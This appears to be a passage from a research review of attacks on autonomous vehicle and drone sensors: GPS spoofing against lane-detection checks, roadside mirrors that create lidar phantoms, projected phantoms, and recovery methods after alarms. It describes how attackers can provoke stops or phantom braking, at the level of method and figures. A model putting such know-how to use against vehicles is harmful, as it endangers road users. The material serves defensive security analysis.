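The researchers also drove a test vehicle about the size of a car along a marked lane in a car park. LD3 kept the average maximum error to 0.36 metres at 4 metres per second and 0.27 metres at 2 metres per second. The vehicle always stopped within 0.1 metres of the lane centre. Without LD3, it was 2.59 metres off centre at the higher speed and 2.23 metres at the lower speed by the time the researchers stopped it with an emergency button.

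This shows that the alarm, steering and brakes can work together on a real vehicle, but the test was easier than motorway driving. The team used software to add the error to the car's estimated position. They also calculated the lane position from the map and the car's unaltered location, so the test did not depend on a camera recognising lane lines. A vehicle moving at 4 metres per second can also stop within a couple of seconds, which leaves an attacker little time to increase the error.

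### Stopping in a live lane

The average speed on the main highway recording was 26.3 metres per second, or about 95 km/h. A car braking at 4 m/s² from that speed takes 26.3 / 4 ≈ 6.6 seconds to stop and covers 26.3² / (2 × 4) ≈ 86 metres. It then stands in a traffic lane. LD3 does not pull the car over, because a car that cannot rely on its position cannot safely find the shoulder.

Shen and colleagues argue that this should not cause a collision in most situations if the vehicle behind keeps a safe distance and speed. They measured only the car's sideways position during the stop, so they did not test this claim. The table gives a rough estimate of the smallest gap that prevents a collision if both vehicles are travelling at 26.3 metres per second when the car in front starts braking at 4 m/s².

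| Following driver's reaction time | Gap needed if the driver brakes at 4 m/s² | Gap needed if the driver brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 seconds | 20 m | 3 m |
| 1.5 seconds | 39 m | 14 m |
| 2 seconds | 53 m | 24 m |

*The Ghost Navigator* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a study of a newer GPS attack, cites typical reaction times of 0.75 to 1.5 seconds. The 2020 FusionRipper paper cites an average of over 2 seconds. A driver who leaves a two-second gap, or 53 metres at this speed, would therefore usually be able to stop. But a driver one second behind, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes no harder than the car in front, would hit it at a relative speed of about 22 km/h. The argument holds for careful drivers, but many drivers on a busy motorway leave a gap of less than two seconds.

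The researchers had been less optimistic in 2020. They argued that automatic braking could not protect a misled car from human drivers who failed to yield in time, for example because they reacted slowly.

In a FusionRipper attack, the vehicle directly behind may be the attacker's. An attacker who expects the stop can leave plenty of room, but the drivers farther back don't know it is coming.

A safe following distance also helps only the vehicles already behind the car when it brakes. After that, every approaching driver has to notice that the car has stopped. A driver travelling at 26.3 metres per second who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 126 metres to stop. The risk continues until the car can move again or someone removes the car. This risk may still be much smaller than that of steering into oncoming traffic, but the LD3 tests do not measure it.

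### When a correct alarm helps the attacker

The zero false-alarm rate measures how often the detector reports an attack during normal driving, so it does not cover these stops. If somebody is sending false GPS signals, the alarm is correct, even if the attacker wanted to trigger it. A provoked alarm therefore counts towards the detection rate, where 100% is the best possible score. Suppose a car with a perfect detector makes 1,000 trips, and attackers try to stop it on ten of them. The detector raises no false alarms on the other 990 trips, but the car stops on all ten that were attacked.

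In the 2020 paper, Shen and colleagues warned that FusionRipper could still cause a denial of service even if it were detected perfectly. Their example was a car stopping in the middle of a highway because it could not locate the shoulder. The 2023 conference paper lists two limitations: simultaneous attacks on the position and the lane detection, and the delay before an attack is detected. The extended version adds roads without lane lines. Neither version lists stops that an attacker causes deliberately.

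LD3 makes such alarms harder to provoke than a direct check on GPS would. A crude false signal would trigger a direct check immediately, because the GPS position would disagree with the lane lines. But LD3 checks the filter's output, and the filter normally rejects crude signals. An attacker has to move the filter's estimate by 0.6 to 0.7 metres to set off the alarm. That is about half the error needed to leave the local roads in the tests, but in the 2020 analysis even the strongest false signals usually moved the estimate by less than 0.5 metres. An attacker who only wants to stop the car would therefore probably still have to exploit the take-over effect.

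Tampering with the lane lines might also provoke the alarm. This would hardly affect the position estimate of a car without LD3, but it can create a mismatch in a car that has it. The extended paper examines data from an earlier attack in which a patch on the road surface changes the apparent shape of the lane lines. The patch can affect the steering only after it has set off the alarm, so the researchers began their test at that point. The car stayed within 0.08 metres of the lane centre on average and stopped almost exactly on it. The researchers present this as evidence that LD3 is robust. That is fair if the attacker wants to push the car out of its lane, but an attacker who wants to stop the car would have succeeded without a radio transmitter. However, the test assumed that the patch would set off the alarm, so it does not show how easily a patch would do so on a real road.

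False GPS signals can also stop a car that has no lane-line check. In *Fooling Perception via Location* (2021), Tang, Shen and Chen simulated a version of Apollo that relied on GPS alone for its position. Apollo uses its position to work out which part of the camera image should contain the next traffic light. A false sideways shift made it search the wrong part, so it found no light and, following a cautious rule in its planner, stopped at a green one. No attack alarm was involved. The right shift caused this in every run. A different shift made Apollo detect the green light at the next junction and drive through a red one.

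### A more predictable attack

LD3 switches off where there are no lane lines, such as in junctions. Its designers considered this a small gap because only 15 of 1,813 FusionRipper attacks, or 0.8%, succeeded on such stretches. An attacker could not choose where this happened, since the take-over effect depends on unpredictable noise.

The *Ghost Navigator* attack is easier to time. Zhang and colleagues found that the filter gives GPS more weight when the car accelerates, and that false signals cause larger errors when the car cruises at higher speeds. Their attacker watches for these moments instead of waiting for a random weakness, and can create one by braking in front of the car to make it slow down and accelerate again. The attack also does not require a vehicle to follow the car in real time.

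Zhang and colleagues compared the two attacks on a Baidu recording, adding positioning errors to make the conditions more realistic. Their attack produced an error large enough to leave the road in 82% of attempts, compared with 59.5% for FusionRipper. The error was large enough to reach the wrong side of the road in 73.5% of attempts, compared with 45.5%. Their attack took an average of 16.6 seconds to produce the error needed to leave the road, compared with 20.2 for FusionRipper. It was also much more consistent, never taking longer than 32 seconds, while some FusionRipper attempts took almost 80. The team also made a real test vehicle running Apollo hit the kerb at speeds of 1 to 4 metres per second by inserting false GPS data into its software.

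They did not test the attack against LD3. On marked roads, LD3 should still be able to detect it, because the detector responds to the resulting error whatever its cause. But cars often accelerate from a standstill at junctions, where LD3 may be off. The attack takes about 17 seconds, though, so the car will often be back on a marked road before the error is large enough to matter. The gap may therefore still be small, but the 0.8% figure comes from FusionRipper and cannot confirm this for the newer attack.

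The LD3 team also argued that combining a road patch with a GPS attack would be very hard, because the attacker would not know where to place the patch. Better timing weakens this argument too, since an attacker who can predict when the filter is vulnerable has a better chance of knowing where to place it. An attacker who only wants to stop the car might also be able to choose a more disruptive place to stop it.

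Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the GPS and lidar positions directly as a defence. They have not tested this, and its alarm might be easier to provoke than LD3's, because a crude false GPS signal would be enough to create a mismatch. *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor* (2025) is about defeating checks that compare GPS with motion sensors. It also explains that many researchers now look for spoofing inside the navigation system because checks on the radio signal may need extra hardware and attackers can adapt their signals to evade them.

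*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) proposes detecting false GPS signals with a model that processes images and text together. According to the paper, a skilled attacker can evade comparisons between sensors if the false route matches both the car's real movements and the road network. A detector that caught such attacks would make deception even harder, but the car would also need a safe response to the alarm. In Chen and colleagues' system, the car discards the GPS data after an alarm and keeps driving.

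## Phantom obstacles and unnecessary braking

An attacker can also stop a car without setting off an alarm, by making it brake for an obstacle that is not there. In 2025, researchers used a few mirrors at the roadside to cause this phantom braking in a real vehicle.

### How a mirror creates an obstacle

A lidar calculates distances on the assumption that each laser pulse travels straight to an object and back. If a pulse hits a mirror, it bounces off, strikes some other surface and returns by way of the mirror. The lidar then records a point in the direction in which it sent the pulse, at this distance:

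measured distance = lidar to mirror + mirror to the other surface

If the mirror is 5 metres from the lidar and the pulse reflects off it onto a wall 4 metres from the mirror, the lidar places a point 9 metres away, 4 metres behind the mirror. Many such points form a copy of the wall in a place that may be empty road.

*Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who places a mirror on the corner of a junction. As a car approaches the turn, some of its lidar pulses bounce off the mirror onto the car's own side and back, so the car may brake for its own reflection. In the outdoor recordings, the researchers angled the mirrors towards a roadside structure.

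The mirrors cost about 60 dollars and emit nothing. They reflect the lidar's own pulses, so some defences against spoofing would not help. Petit and colleagues suggested in 2015 that a lidar could skip a pulse to expose a foreign light source, but a mirror would return nothing during the skipped pulse. Giving each pulse a recognisable pattern would also fail, because the reflection would carry the same pattern. Hallyburton and Pajic also made a vehicle avoid people who were not there, but they first had to plant code inside its lidar.

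The test vehicle was a Kia Soul with a lidar on the roof, running the open-source driving software Autoware. A person drove it in the first tests so the team could record what the software detected. With two mirror tiles, Autoware reported an "unknown" object with low confidence but still treated it as an obstacle. It classified the phantom as a car with 65% confidence with four tiles and 74% with six. Autoware also combines several lidar frames into a map of free and occupied space, which kept the phantom in place from one frame to the next.

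### Where the car stopped

Yahia and colleagues then had Autoware drive the car along a route with a turn, at 8 km/h on a closed site, towards six mirror tiles. They changed only the mirrors' angle relative to the lidar's forward direction.

| Mirror angle | Where the phantom appeared | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | Less than 3 metres away, with the car well into the turn | Made an abrupt emergency stop |
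| 45° | Somewhat farther away, as the car entered the turn | Stopped partway through the turn |
| 60° | More than 5 metres away, before the turn | Stopped well short of the junction |

The late stop at 30° was the harshest, although the low speed did not require hard braking. A car at 8 km/h can stop within 3 metres by braking gently, at about 0.8 m/s². The project's website, *Research Summary*, attributes the jolt to delays in the system, but neither it nor the paper gives a figure for the deceleration. At 20 km/h, the top of the range that Yahia and colleagues consider typical near junctions, stopping within 3 metres would take emergency braking of about 5 m/s², even with no delay.

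According to the paper, the car stopped "in every successful attack", but the paper does not give the number of runs or failures. The 100% success rate advertised on the website means that every mirror configuration caused some error in what the software detected, not that the car braked every time. The tests therefore show that an attacker can cause all three kinds of stop, but not how reliably. The team tested only one family of lidar, in clear, dry weather.

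In a simulator, the team added a second car behind the first. The first car braked from just over 25 km/h to a standstill in about a second, and the second car ran into it. The same thing happened with three different mirror set-ups, one of which produced only about 25 false lidar points. The website's timeline puts the collision one second after the phantom appeared. In that second, a car holding a steady speed could have gained only about 3.5 metres on the braking car, so the second car must have been following at roughly that distance, or half a second behind. The simulation therefore shows only what happens to a driver who follows very closely.

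Autoware worked as designed throughout. It detected what seemed to be an obstacle in its path and stopped as it normally would, without raising an alarm.

### What a camera comparison would change

The obstacle detector in these tests used only lidar. A camera would have shown no car where the lidar showed one, so a consistency check could have caught the mismatch. The benefit of such a check to the vehicle depends on which of the three rules for disagreement it follows.

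If the vehicle brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle, the camera changes nothing. The car still stops for the phantom.

If the car brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle, it drives past the mirror, and the attack fails. But at other times the camera may be wrong. Yahia and colleagues give the example of a real obstacle in poor light, which a lidar detects clearly and a camera misses. The same rule would dismiss that obstacle as a phantom, and the car could hit it. An attacker who can blind the camera could create the same situation in daylight.

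If the vehicle goes to fallback when the sensors disagree, it does not hit the unlit obstacle, but the mirror still stops it. Unlike ordinary phantom braking, this stop involves an alarm, which gives the operator a reason to look for an attack. The stop may also last longer, because a driverless car in fallback may have to wait for a person to release it, while a car that brakes for a phantom can move off as soon as the phantom disappears.

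Yahia and colleagues suggest a softer response, in which the vehicle treats the suspect detection as less certain or slows down until later readings confirm or rule out the obstacle. This might work well against mirror attacks, because the reflection reaches the lidar only within a limited range of positions, about 3 to 8 metres from the mirror in their tests. A car that creeps forward may leave that range and no longer detect the phantom, whereas a car that stops inside it could keep detecting the phantom indefinitely. The team has not tested this, and an attacker would still have slowed the car.

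The choice would be easier if the second sensor could show that the road is empty, not just fail to detect anything on it. Yahia and colleagues tried a thermal camera, which works in the dark. Where a car appeared in the lidar data, the thermal image showed the same temperature as the surrounding ground. This is good evidence against a running car or a pedestrian, but a concrete block that has been outside all day may also be close to the temperature of the road. The team lists hot weather and low resolution as further limits, and reports example images rather than detection rates.

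The same mirrors can also hide an obstacle. Yahia and colleagues put a traffic cone 4 metres in front of the stationary car, placed a mirror between them, and made two ten-second recordings at each of four angles. The cone disappeared from the lidar data every time, and Autoware's map showed free road in its place. The team expects a camera to notice an object hidden this way, but a mirror that blocks the lidar's view would probably also block the view of a camera mounted nearby. Unless the camera software recognised the mirror itself as an obstacle, both sensors would show a clear road, and none of the three rules would stop the car.

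### Projected people and road signs

Phantoms that only a camera detects predate the mirror attack. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi and colleagues projected an image of a pedestrian onto the road, and a Tesla Model X on Autopilot braked for it. They also inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard for a fraction of a second, and the Tesla stopped in the road. The car also had a forward radar, but radar can't detect a flat image. The camera's detection of a pedestrian was apparently enough to make the car brake, as it would be under the "either" rule.

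Nassi and colleagues proposed a camera-only defence that checks whether an object is real using its light, surface, apparent depth and fit with its surroundings. This kind of defence became more important after Tesla stopped fitting radar, because the newer cars had no second type of sensor to confirm that a distant pedestrian was real.

Later researchers replaced the visible projector with infrared lasers, whose patterns some cameras register but people cannot see, so a driver would not know why the car had braked. Infrared light had no effect, however, on the camera that Yan and colleagues tested in 2016.

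### When the camera and lidar agree on a phantom

An attacker can use a mirror to fool the lidar and a projector to fool the camera. If the attacker could create the same phantom in both sensors at once, the residual between them would be close to zero and a consistency check would raise no alarm. The vehicle would brake under all three rules, so the attacker would not need to provoke an alarm.

Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, tested part of this idea on recorded data. They added a false car to 200 scenes from KITTI, a public collection of street recordings, and a false pedestrian to another 200. Each phantom consisted of a patch in the camera image and a matching cluster of lidar points, 20 to 40 metres ahead. They counted an attack as successful if the detection software reported the right kind of object in the intended place with a confidence above 0.5. The attack succeeded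 with 176 of the cars and 166 of the pedestrians, or 85.5% of the phantoms.

The phantom pedestrians that passed the confidence threshold did so narrowly. Half of them scored 0.56 or less, so a vehicle that required 0.6 would have rejected more than half of them, along with some real pedestrians.

It is unclear how much the camera contributed to this result. The software that Khan and Hasan describe attaches image information to each lidar point and then looks for objects in the combined data, rather than comparing camera detections with lidar detections. They did not repeat the test with only the lidar points, so the false points might have produced many of the detections by themselves. The experiment shows that this software usually accepts a phantom that is consistent across both sensors, but it does not show that the same phantom would have failed without the camera patch or that it would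 pass a separate consistency check.

Khan and Hasan also didn't build any attack hardware. On the road, an attacker would have to make a projection and a spoofed lidar signal line up at the same spot as seen from a moving car, within the same sensor cycle of about a tenth of a second. The attacker would also need a good estimate of the relative positions of the car's camera and lidar. Khan and Hasan list sensor noise, timing and changing light as obstacles that their simulation leaves out. Their 85.5% success rate therefore assumes that the attacker has already delivered both signals correctly, which is the hardest part of the attack.

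The mirror attack is far easier, but a camera comparison can detect it, so the check currently makes phantom braking considerably harder. However, the mirror would still stop the car under the third rule.

### How emergency brakes respond to false objects

A phantom causes harm only if the vehicle's controllers act on it. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, studied the controllers' response in a simulator. They inserted errors directly into the list of objects that the lidar software passed to the automatic emergency brake and the adaptive cruise control, so their results don't show how often an attacker could create a phantom.

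The emergency brake activated when the time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds. Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it, so a car travelling at 25 metres per second would brake for a stationary phantom within 30 metres. The brake activated in 6.1% of the 720 runs without errors, always for a real hazard.

With phantoms added, it activated in 41.8% of the highway runs. In almost three quarters of these cases, the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds, but the car had already begun to brake hard. In 38.7% of the affected runs, the gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 seconds immediately afterwards.

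Ganiuly and colleagues then required an object to appear in three consecutive frames before the emergency brake could act on it, which cut false braking by 63.7%. If the reduction was the same on the highway, phantoms would still have triggered the brake in about 15% of runs. The rule works against brief phantoms but would do little against the mirror at 60°, which produced a stable phantom for much of the car's approach.

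Waiting for a third frame also delays braking when the obstacle is real. At ten frames a second, the third frame arrives 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 25 metres per second travels 5 metres in that time. Shimizu and colleagues found the same trade-off in their radar simulation.

The conflict gets worse if an attacker can make a real obstacle repeatedly disappear and reappear in the data. When Ganiuly and colleagues made the car ahead disappear from the data for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of the highway runs ended in a collision. The controller treated the car as a new object when it reappeared, and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. A three-frame rule that restarts its count each time the obstacle reappears would add to this delay.

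They therefore tested another safeguard, which slows the vehicle whenever its detections become unstable. It reduced these collisions from 27.3% to 9.4% of runs and made journeys 6.8% longer. Here, too, the safeguard can cause disruption, because an attacker who can make detections flicker can now slow the car at will. Even without safeguards, though, objects that came and went from frame to frame made the car brake and accelerate repeatedly in 52.4% of runs. The mirror at 45° produced this kind of flickering in the lidar data, so the problem is not confined to simulated errors.

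### What unnecessary braking does to other traffic

Regulators have collected data on unnecessary braking for years, although the cases below concern suspected faults, not attacks. In the largest, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars, closing the investigation with *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). NHTSA had received 1,182 complaints about sudden slowing with driver assistance switched on, and Tesla's records contained 25,731 reports. NHTSA identified no collisions.

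A typical complaint described a loss of 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, after which the driver pressed the accelerator. The cars did not stop. If the driver behind did not react, a loss of 20 mph over three seconds would shorten the gap by about 13 metres in that time. A driver one second behind at 70 mph has a gap of about 31 metres. The regulator cited the low hazard when it closed the case, but added that the closure was not a finding that no defect exists.

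Some of Tesla's data fitted its mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone, as would be expected if radar had been helping to reject false objects. But complaints also rose with news coverage, and Tesla changed its software in early 2022, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of removing the radar. By 2025, new incidents had fallen to 19 a year.

Automatic emergency braking in Hondas has a worse record. In April 2024, NHTSA counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might relate to false activations in CR-Vs and Accords. Honda suggested that some customers had not understood the system's limits, while many owners complained that dealers could not reproduce the problem or called it normal. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* covers an estimated 295,125 Honda Insights and Passports, with 475 reports, three alleged crashes and eight injuries. In July 2026,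 Honda's *Product Update* (2026) offered new braking software for some Accords and CR-Vs. These reports come from owners and Honda, and NHTSA had not established that false braking caused each crash.

Driverless taxis are the closest comparison because nobody on board can press the accelerator. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) examined 7,632 hard-braking events in Cruise vehicles and found that the vehicles had contributed to ten crashes, or about one for every 760 events. Four of the crashes injured a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or pedestrian. The count includes every event above a set deceleration, whether or not the braking was justified, so the crash rate for needless braking could be higher.

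The numbers for Zoox, which had 258 vehicles, are smaller, but the pattern is the same. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) links hard braking to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused injuries. Both companies recalled their software and attributed the braking partly to wrong predictions about other road users, so the vehicles may not have been reacting to a false object. A person riding close behind faces the same danger whatever made the vehicle brake.

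In the Cruise investigation, the agency also reviewed cases of vehicles that stopped and did not move. None led to a crash or an injury, although the agency warned that the risk depended heavily on where the vehicle stood and how visible it was. Sudden braking therefore did more recorded harm than standing still. This favours slowing gradually for a doubtful object when there is enough distance, but the mirror at 30° left the car less than 3 metres. The crash rates from these investigations may also understate the danger of a deliberate attack, because someone who sets up a mirror can choose a bend with fast traffic or a street full of cyclists, whereas ordinary faults occur wherever the car happens to be.

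## Driving on after an alarm: experiments in recovery without stopping

A provoked alarm is much less useful to an attacker if the vehicle can safely keep going after it. Engineers call this recovery. The vehicle replaces suspect sensor readings with estimates and continues its trip. Researchers have tested recovery mostly on drones and small rovers. A drone needs it more urgently than a car because it cannot brake to a stop on the ground, and false readings of its tilt can make it crash within seconds.

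### Failsafes that an attacker can set off

Behzadan (2017), in *Cyber-Physical Attacks on UAS Networks*, pointed out that attackers can exploit a drone's fault handling. A drone typically hovers during a temporary fault and returns to base if the fault persists. If it hovers whenever it loses its radio link, an attacker can jam the link to hold it in place, where it is easier to capture or destroy. Some military drones destroy themselves on capture, and Behzadan warned that false sensor readings might also trigger this self-destruction.

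Behzadan offered an argument rather than experimental results, but common drone software does contain such triggers. ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, compares its sensor readings with its own prediction of the drone's motion. According to Erba, Castellanos and colleagues (2024), in *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation*, ArduPilot lands the drone if the residual stays above a threshold for more than a second. An attacker may not need an alarm. In a survey of sensor spoofing, Xu, Han and colleagues describe an attack that makes a drone land by faking a position inside a no-fly zone.

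Landing is a drone's nearest equivalent to a minimal risk condition, but it is not always safe. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2024) note in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* that the drone may land in dangerous terrain or where the attacker can capture it.

### Recovery step by step

Choi, Kate and colleagues (2020), in *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles*, built what they call software sensors. They fitted a motion model to a vehicle's logs to predict the vehicle's next position, speed and tilt from its current state and commands. They then converted each prediction into the reading a physical sensor should give, for example altitude into air pressure.

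1. **Detection.** The autopilot adds up the differences between each physical sensor and its software counterpart over a short window, 0.575 seconds on one drone. It raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold.
2. **Identification.** Each sensor has its own comparison, so the alarm shows which one to distrust.
3. **Replacement.** The autopilot ignores that sensor and uses the predictions.
4. **Return.** Once the difference has stayed small for a set number of checks, the autopilot goes back to the physical sensor.

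In normal operation, the software resets its predictions to the physical readings at the start of each window, which stops small errors from building up. During an attack it has no trustworthy reading to reset to, so the estimate drifts.

Choi and colleagues tested this on a real quadcopter, a real rover and four simulated vehicles. Like most researchers in this field, they inserted the false readings in software instead of attacking the sensors physically. When the quadcopter's GPS reported a position 20 metres to the left of the true one, the unprotected drone flew off course to the right. With recovery, it stayed close to its square route.

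The quadcopter had three gyroscopes, which measure rotation. A majority vote among them fails once two give false readings. The software sensors could handle false readings from two gyroscopes, or even all three, though with all three recovery lasted only about 3 seconds. Adding data from the accelerometers and compasses extended that time. In most other cases, recovery lasted at least 10 seconds. The chosen settings never activated recovery needlessly in 20 missions without an attack, and missed no attacks in another 20. In simulation, however, winds above 27 mph (43 km/h) pushed the error over the threshold.

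Choi and colleagues intended the ten seconds as time for an emergency landing or for a person to take control. Studies of highly automated vehicles suggest that a person needs 3 to 7 seconds to take over. Ten seconds is too short to finish most trips, so their method makes the disruption safer but does not prevent it if the attack continues.

### The cost of distrusting every sensor

Some recovery methods don't try to identify which sensors were attacked. After an alarm, they ignore all the sensors and use a motion model to estimate the vehicle's current state from the last one recorded before the attack. This allows for the worst case, in which every sensor is compromised, but it discards good data when some sensors are still reliable.

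Dash and colleagues tried an existing method of this kind on a real drone. They falsified readings from two of its five types of sensor, the GPS and the accelerometer, during take-off and again during landing. The recovery software ignored all five types, so the drone had no measurement of its height and climbed to 18 metres instead of its target of 10. It later touched down 15 metres from its destination.

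Their own system, DeLorean, identifies which sensors are giving false readings before it acts. It tracks how much each quantity, such as position or tilt, changes from moment to moment. In normal flight these changes stay below a limit, which the team set at three standard deviations above the median. If two successive changes in a quantity both exceed the limit, DeLorean stops using the sensor that supplies it. It then estimates only the missing quantities and keeps using the other sensors. On a similar flight, it kept the drone within 1.5 metres of its course during the take-off attack and landed it at the destination.

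The table compares the two approaches in simulation. The delay is the increase in mission time.

| Types of sensor under attack | Success, distrusting all | Success, distrusting those identified | Delay, distrusting all | Delay, distrusting those identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100% | 14.5% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 84% | 100% | 14.7% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 84% | 100% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 82% | 88% | 12.4% | 10.3% |
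| 5 | 82% | 82% | 12.6% | 12.6% |

Identifying which sensors are under attack helps most when few are attacked, and makes no difference when every sensor gives false readings. In the same tests, vehicles using Choi and colleagues' software sensors completed 64% of missions with one sensor type under attack, 20% with two and none with three or more. These tests were harder than Choi and colleagues' own because the vehicle had to reach its destination, not just stay on course for some seconds.

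DeLorean identified the right sensors in 95% of simulated attacks. Simpler methods, which flag any sensor whose residual exceeds a threshold, did so in 56% to 63%. In a light wind that caused false alarms, the simpler methods started recovery in 15% to 20% of attack-free missions, adding more than 10% to mission time on average. DeLorean started recovery in 5%, adding about 1%. Each figure comes from only 20 missions, so 5% is a single mission.

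This second check helps with false alarms caused by wind but probably not with provoked alarms. Wind triggers the detector even though the sensors are working correctly, so an independent diagnosis can overrule the alarm. An attacker provokes an alarm by falsifying a sensor's readings, so a correct diagnosis confirms the alarm.

DeLorean completed every mission on three real drones and a rover when up to three types of sensor were under attack, and 80% to 90% of missions when four or five were. None of the vehicles crashed, but the team assumed that the route had no obstacles.

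### Recovery among obstacles

Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024), in *SpecGuard*, dropped that assumption. They trained a neural network to take over the controls after an alarm while obeying the mission's rules, such as keeping 5 metres from obstacles and staying inside a boundary. In training, the network received more reward the further it stayed from breaking a rule, so it learned to correct its course early. It was also trained against a second network that learned to time and vary the attacks.

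In simulated suburbs, city streets and other settings, SpecGuard completed 92% of missions with one type of sensor under an obvious attack and 90% under a stealthy one. It had no collisions, even in the missions that failed. Attacks typically delayed a mission by 3% to 7%. SpecGuard also completed 18 of 20 missions on a real drone and all 20 on a real rover. When attacks falsified GPS and gyroscope readings together, SpecGuard broke at least one rule in 24% of cases, almost twice the rate for a single sensor.

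DeLorean completed only about 46% of missions under obvious attacks in these tests, and 81% of its failures were collisions. Part of the gap with its earlier results may come from a stricter definition of success, which required a vehicle to finish within 5 metres of its destination instead of 10. But the collisions suggest that the empty routes in the earlier tests had made recovery look easier than it is.

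Other researchers have used machine learning to reduce the preparation that recovery requires. *Recovery-by-Learning* estimates a vehicle's state from its other sensors and past data, so its designers did not need to know the vehicle's dynamics in advance. In *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones*, Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025) address how to choose a safe destination, which engineers normally have to do before the flight. Their existing method guides a drone back to a safe height after a spoofed altitude reading, and it did slightly better when it kept using the healthy sensors. They propose adding an AI model that picks a landing place from the camera image, such as an empty roof instead of a crowded one. The model might pick somewhere unsafe or out of reach, so they also plan a separate program to check its choice. They have not yet evaluated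 the complete system.

### Identifying the attacked sensor on a car

These drone methods deal with sensors that measure the vehicle's own motion. A car also depends on lidar and cameras to detect other road users, and *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to identify which of these sensors is under attack.

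The system compares the distances measured by a pair of stereo cameras with those from the lidar or another pair of cameras, point by point across the image. The residual is the share of points that clearly disagree. Each comparison involves three sensors and fails if any of them is under attack, so the pattern of failures shows which sensor is being attacked. The patterns below are for a car with a lidar and cameras A, B and C, where every comparison includes C.

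| Sensor under attack | Lidar, A and C | Lidar, B and C | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Lidar | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Camera A | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Camera B | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Camera C | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree |

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 recorded street scenes, adding either a false object to the lidar data or a patch of glare to a camera image. At the best setting, which allowed each comparison a false alarm in 1% of normal scenes, the system identified the correct sensor in 98% of cases. At ten scenes a second, each comparison would raise one false alarm every ten seconds, unless the car waited for the mismatch to last. With the thresholds set high enough to avoid any false alarm in the normal recordings, the system still identified the correct sensor in 96% of cases.

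Comparing distances point by point also worked much better than comparing lists of detected objects. In tests with one lidar and two cameras, it detected over 99% of attacks, while the object comparison detected at most 65%. The point-by-point comparison often missed patches of glare that covered less than about 15% of the image, but these did little harm to object detection.

With three cameras and a lidar, the method can identify at most one attacked sensor, and each additional camera raises that limit by one. If an attacker dazzled both cameras A and B, all three comparisons would fail, and the system would wrongly identify camera C, the only healthy one, as the attacked sensor. A car that then discarded C would be left with the false images from A and B.

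Zhang and colleagues suggest that a car could keep driving with the sensors still considered reliable, but they did not test this on a vehicle or in a driving simulator.

### Why a car is harder to recover than a drone

The success criteria for drones allow errors that would be dangerous on a road. DeLorean's missions counted as successful if the vehicle finished within 10 metres of its destination, and SpecGuard's within 5. An error of about 90 centimetres can be enough to take a car off a local road.

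A motion model may not be able to close this gap. SAVIOR's model, for example, lost more than that within a second on a winding road. A motion model also describes only the vehicle, so it can estimate where the car will be in one second but not whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road. A car that loses its lidar therefore needs another sensor that covers the same area, and software that can drive with it. The tactical vehicle at Duke stopped when its lidar shut down, even though its camera showed a clear path.

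Cars have more independent ways to measure their position than most drones. A car that has detected false GPS data could in principle steer by its lidar and map as long as the map is good, without the drift that limits a motion model. Chen and colleagues' system follows the same idea by discarding the GPS data after an alarm.

LD3 stops the car in its lane rather than pulling over, because a car that cannot rely on its position cannot safely find the shoulder. Continuing the trip is risky for the same reason. LD3 also compares only two distances, and an attacker might have falsified either. Its rule for weighting them is good enough for a few seconds of braking, but it cannot reliably identify which one is false.

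The car could use the lidar's position as a third estimate to compare with the others. But it would have to compare them before the filter merges them, because a successful FusionRipper attack makes the filter reject the lidar position.

### Slowing down on the remaining sensors

A car might not need full recovery to avoid stopping in a live lane. It could slow to a speed at which its remaining sensors are good enough, then drive to a safer place.

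Suppose a car has lost its lidar and its cameras reliably detect obstacles up to 40 metres away. If the software takes half a second to react and the brakes slow the car at 4 m/s², the car can travel at up to about 58 km/h and still stop within that distance. If rain or darkness halves the range to 20 metres, the safe speed falls to about 39 km/h.

Driving on at 58 km/h can be much safer than stopping on a motorway. A driver approaching at 95 km/h closes on the slower car at only 37 km/h, and the slower car can still move to an exit or a lay-by. If its condition gets worse, it can also stop in 32 metres, little more than a third of the distance it would need from 95 km/h. But the calculation assumes that the cameras detect everything within their range and that the car can still steer accurately, so it does not apply to a car that can no longer determine its position.

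As with Ganiuly and colleagues' safeguard, the attacker would still have slowed the car and probably ended its trip, but would no longer decide exactly where it stops.

### Provoking the recovery itself

An attacker who knows how a vehicle recovers can plan for it, for example by prolonging the attack. In the DeLorean tests, the attacker could reach the vehicle only within 200 metres, a distance that a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers in 20 seconds. The attacker in FusionRipper follows the car, so the attack could continue for minutes, long after an estimate from a motion model has become useless.

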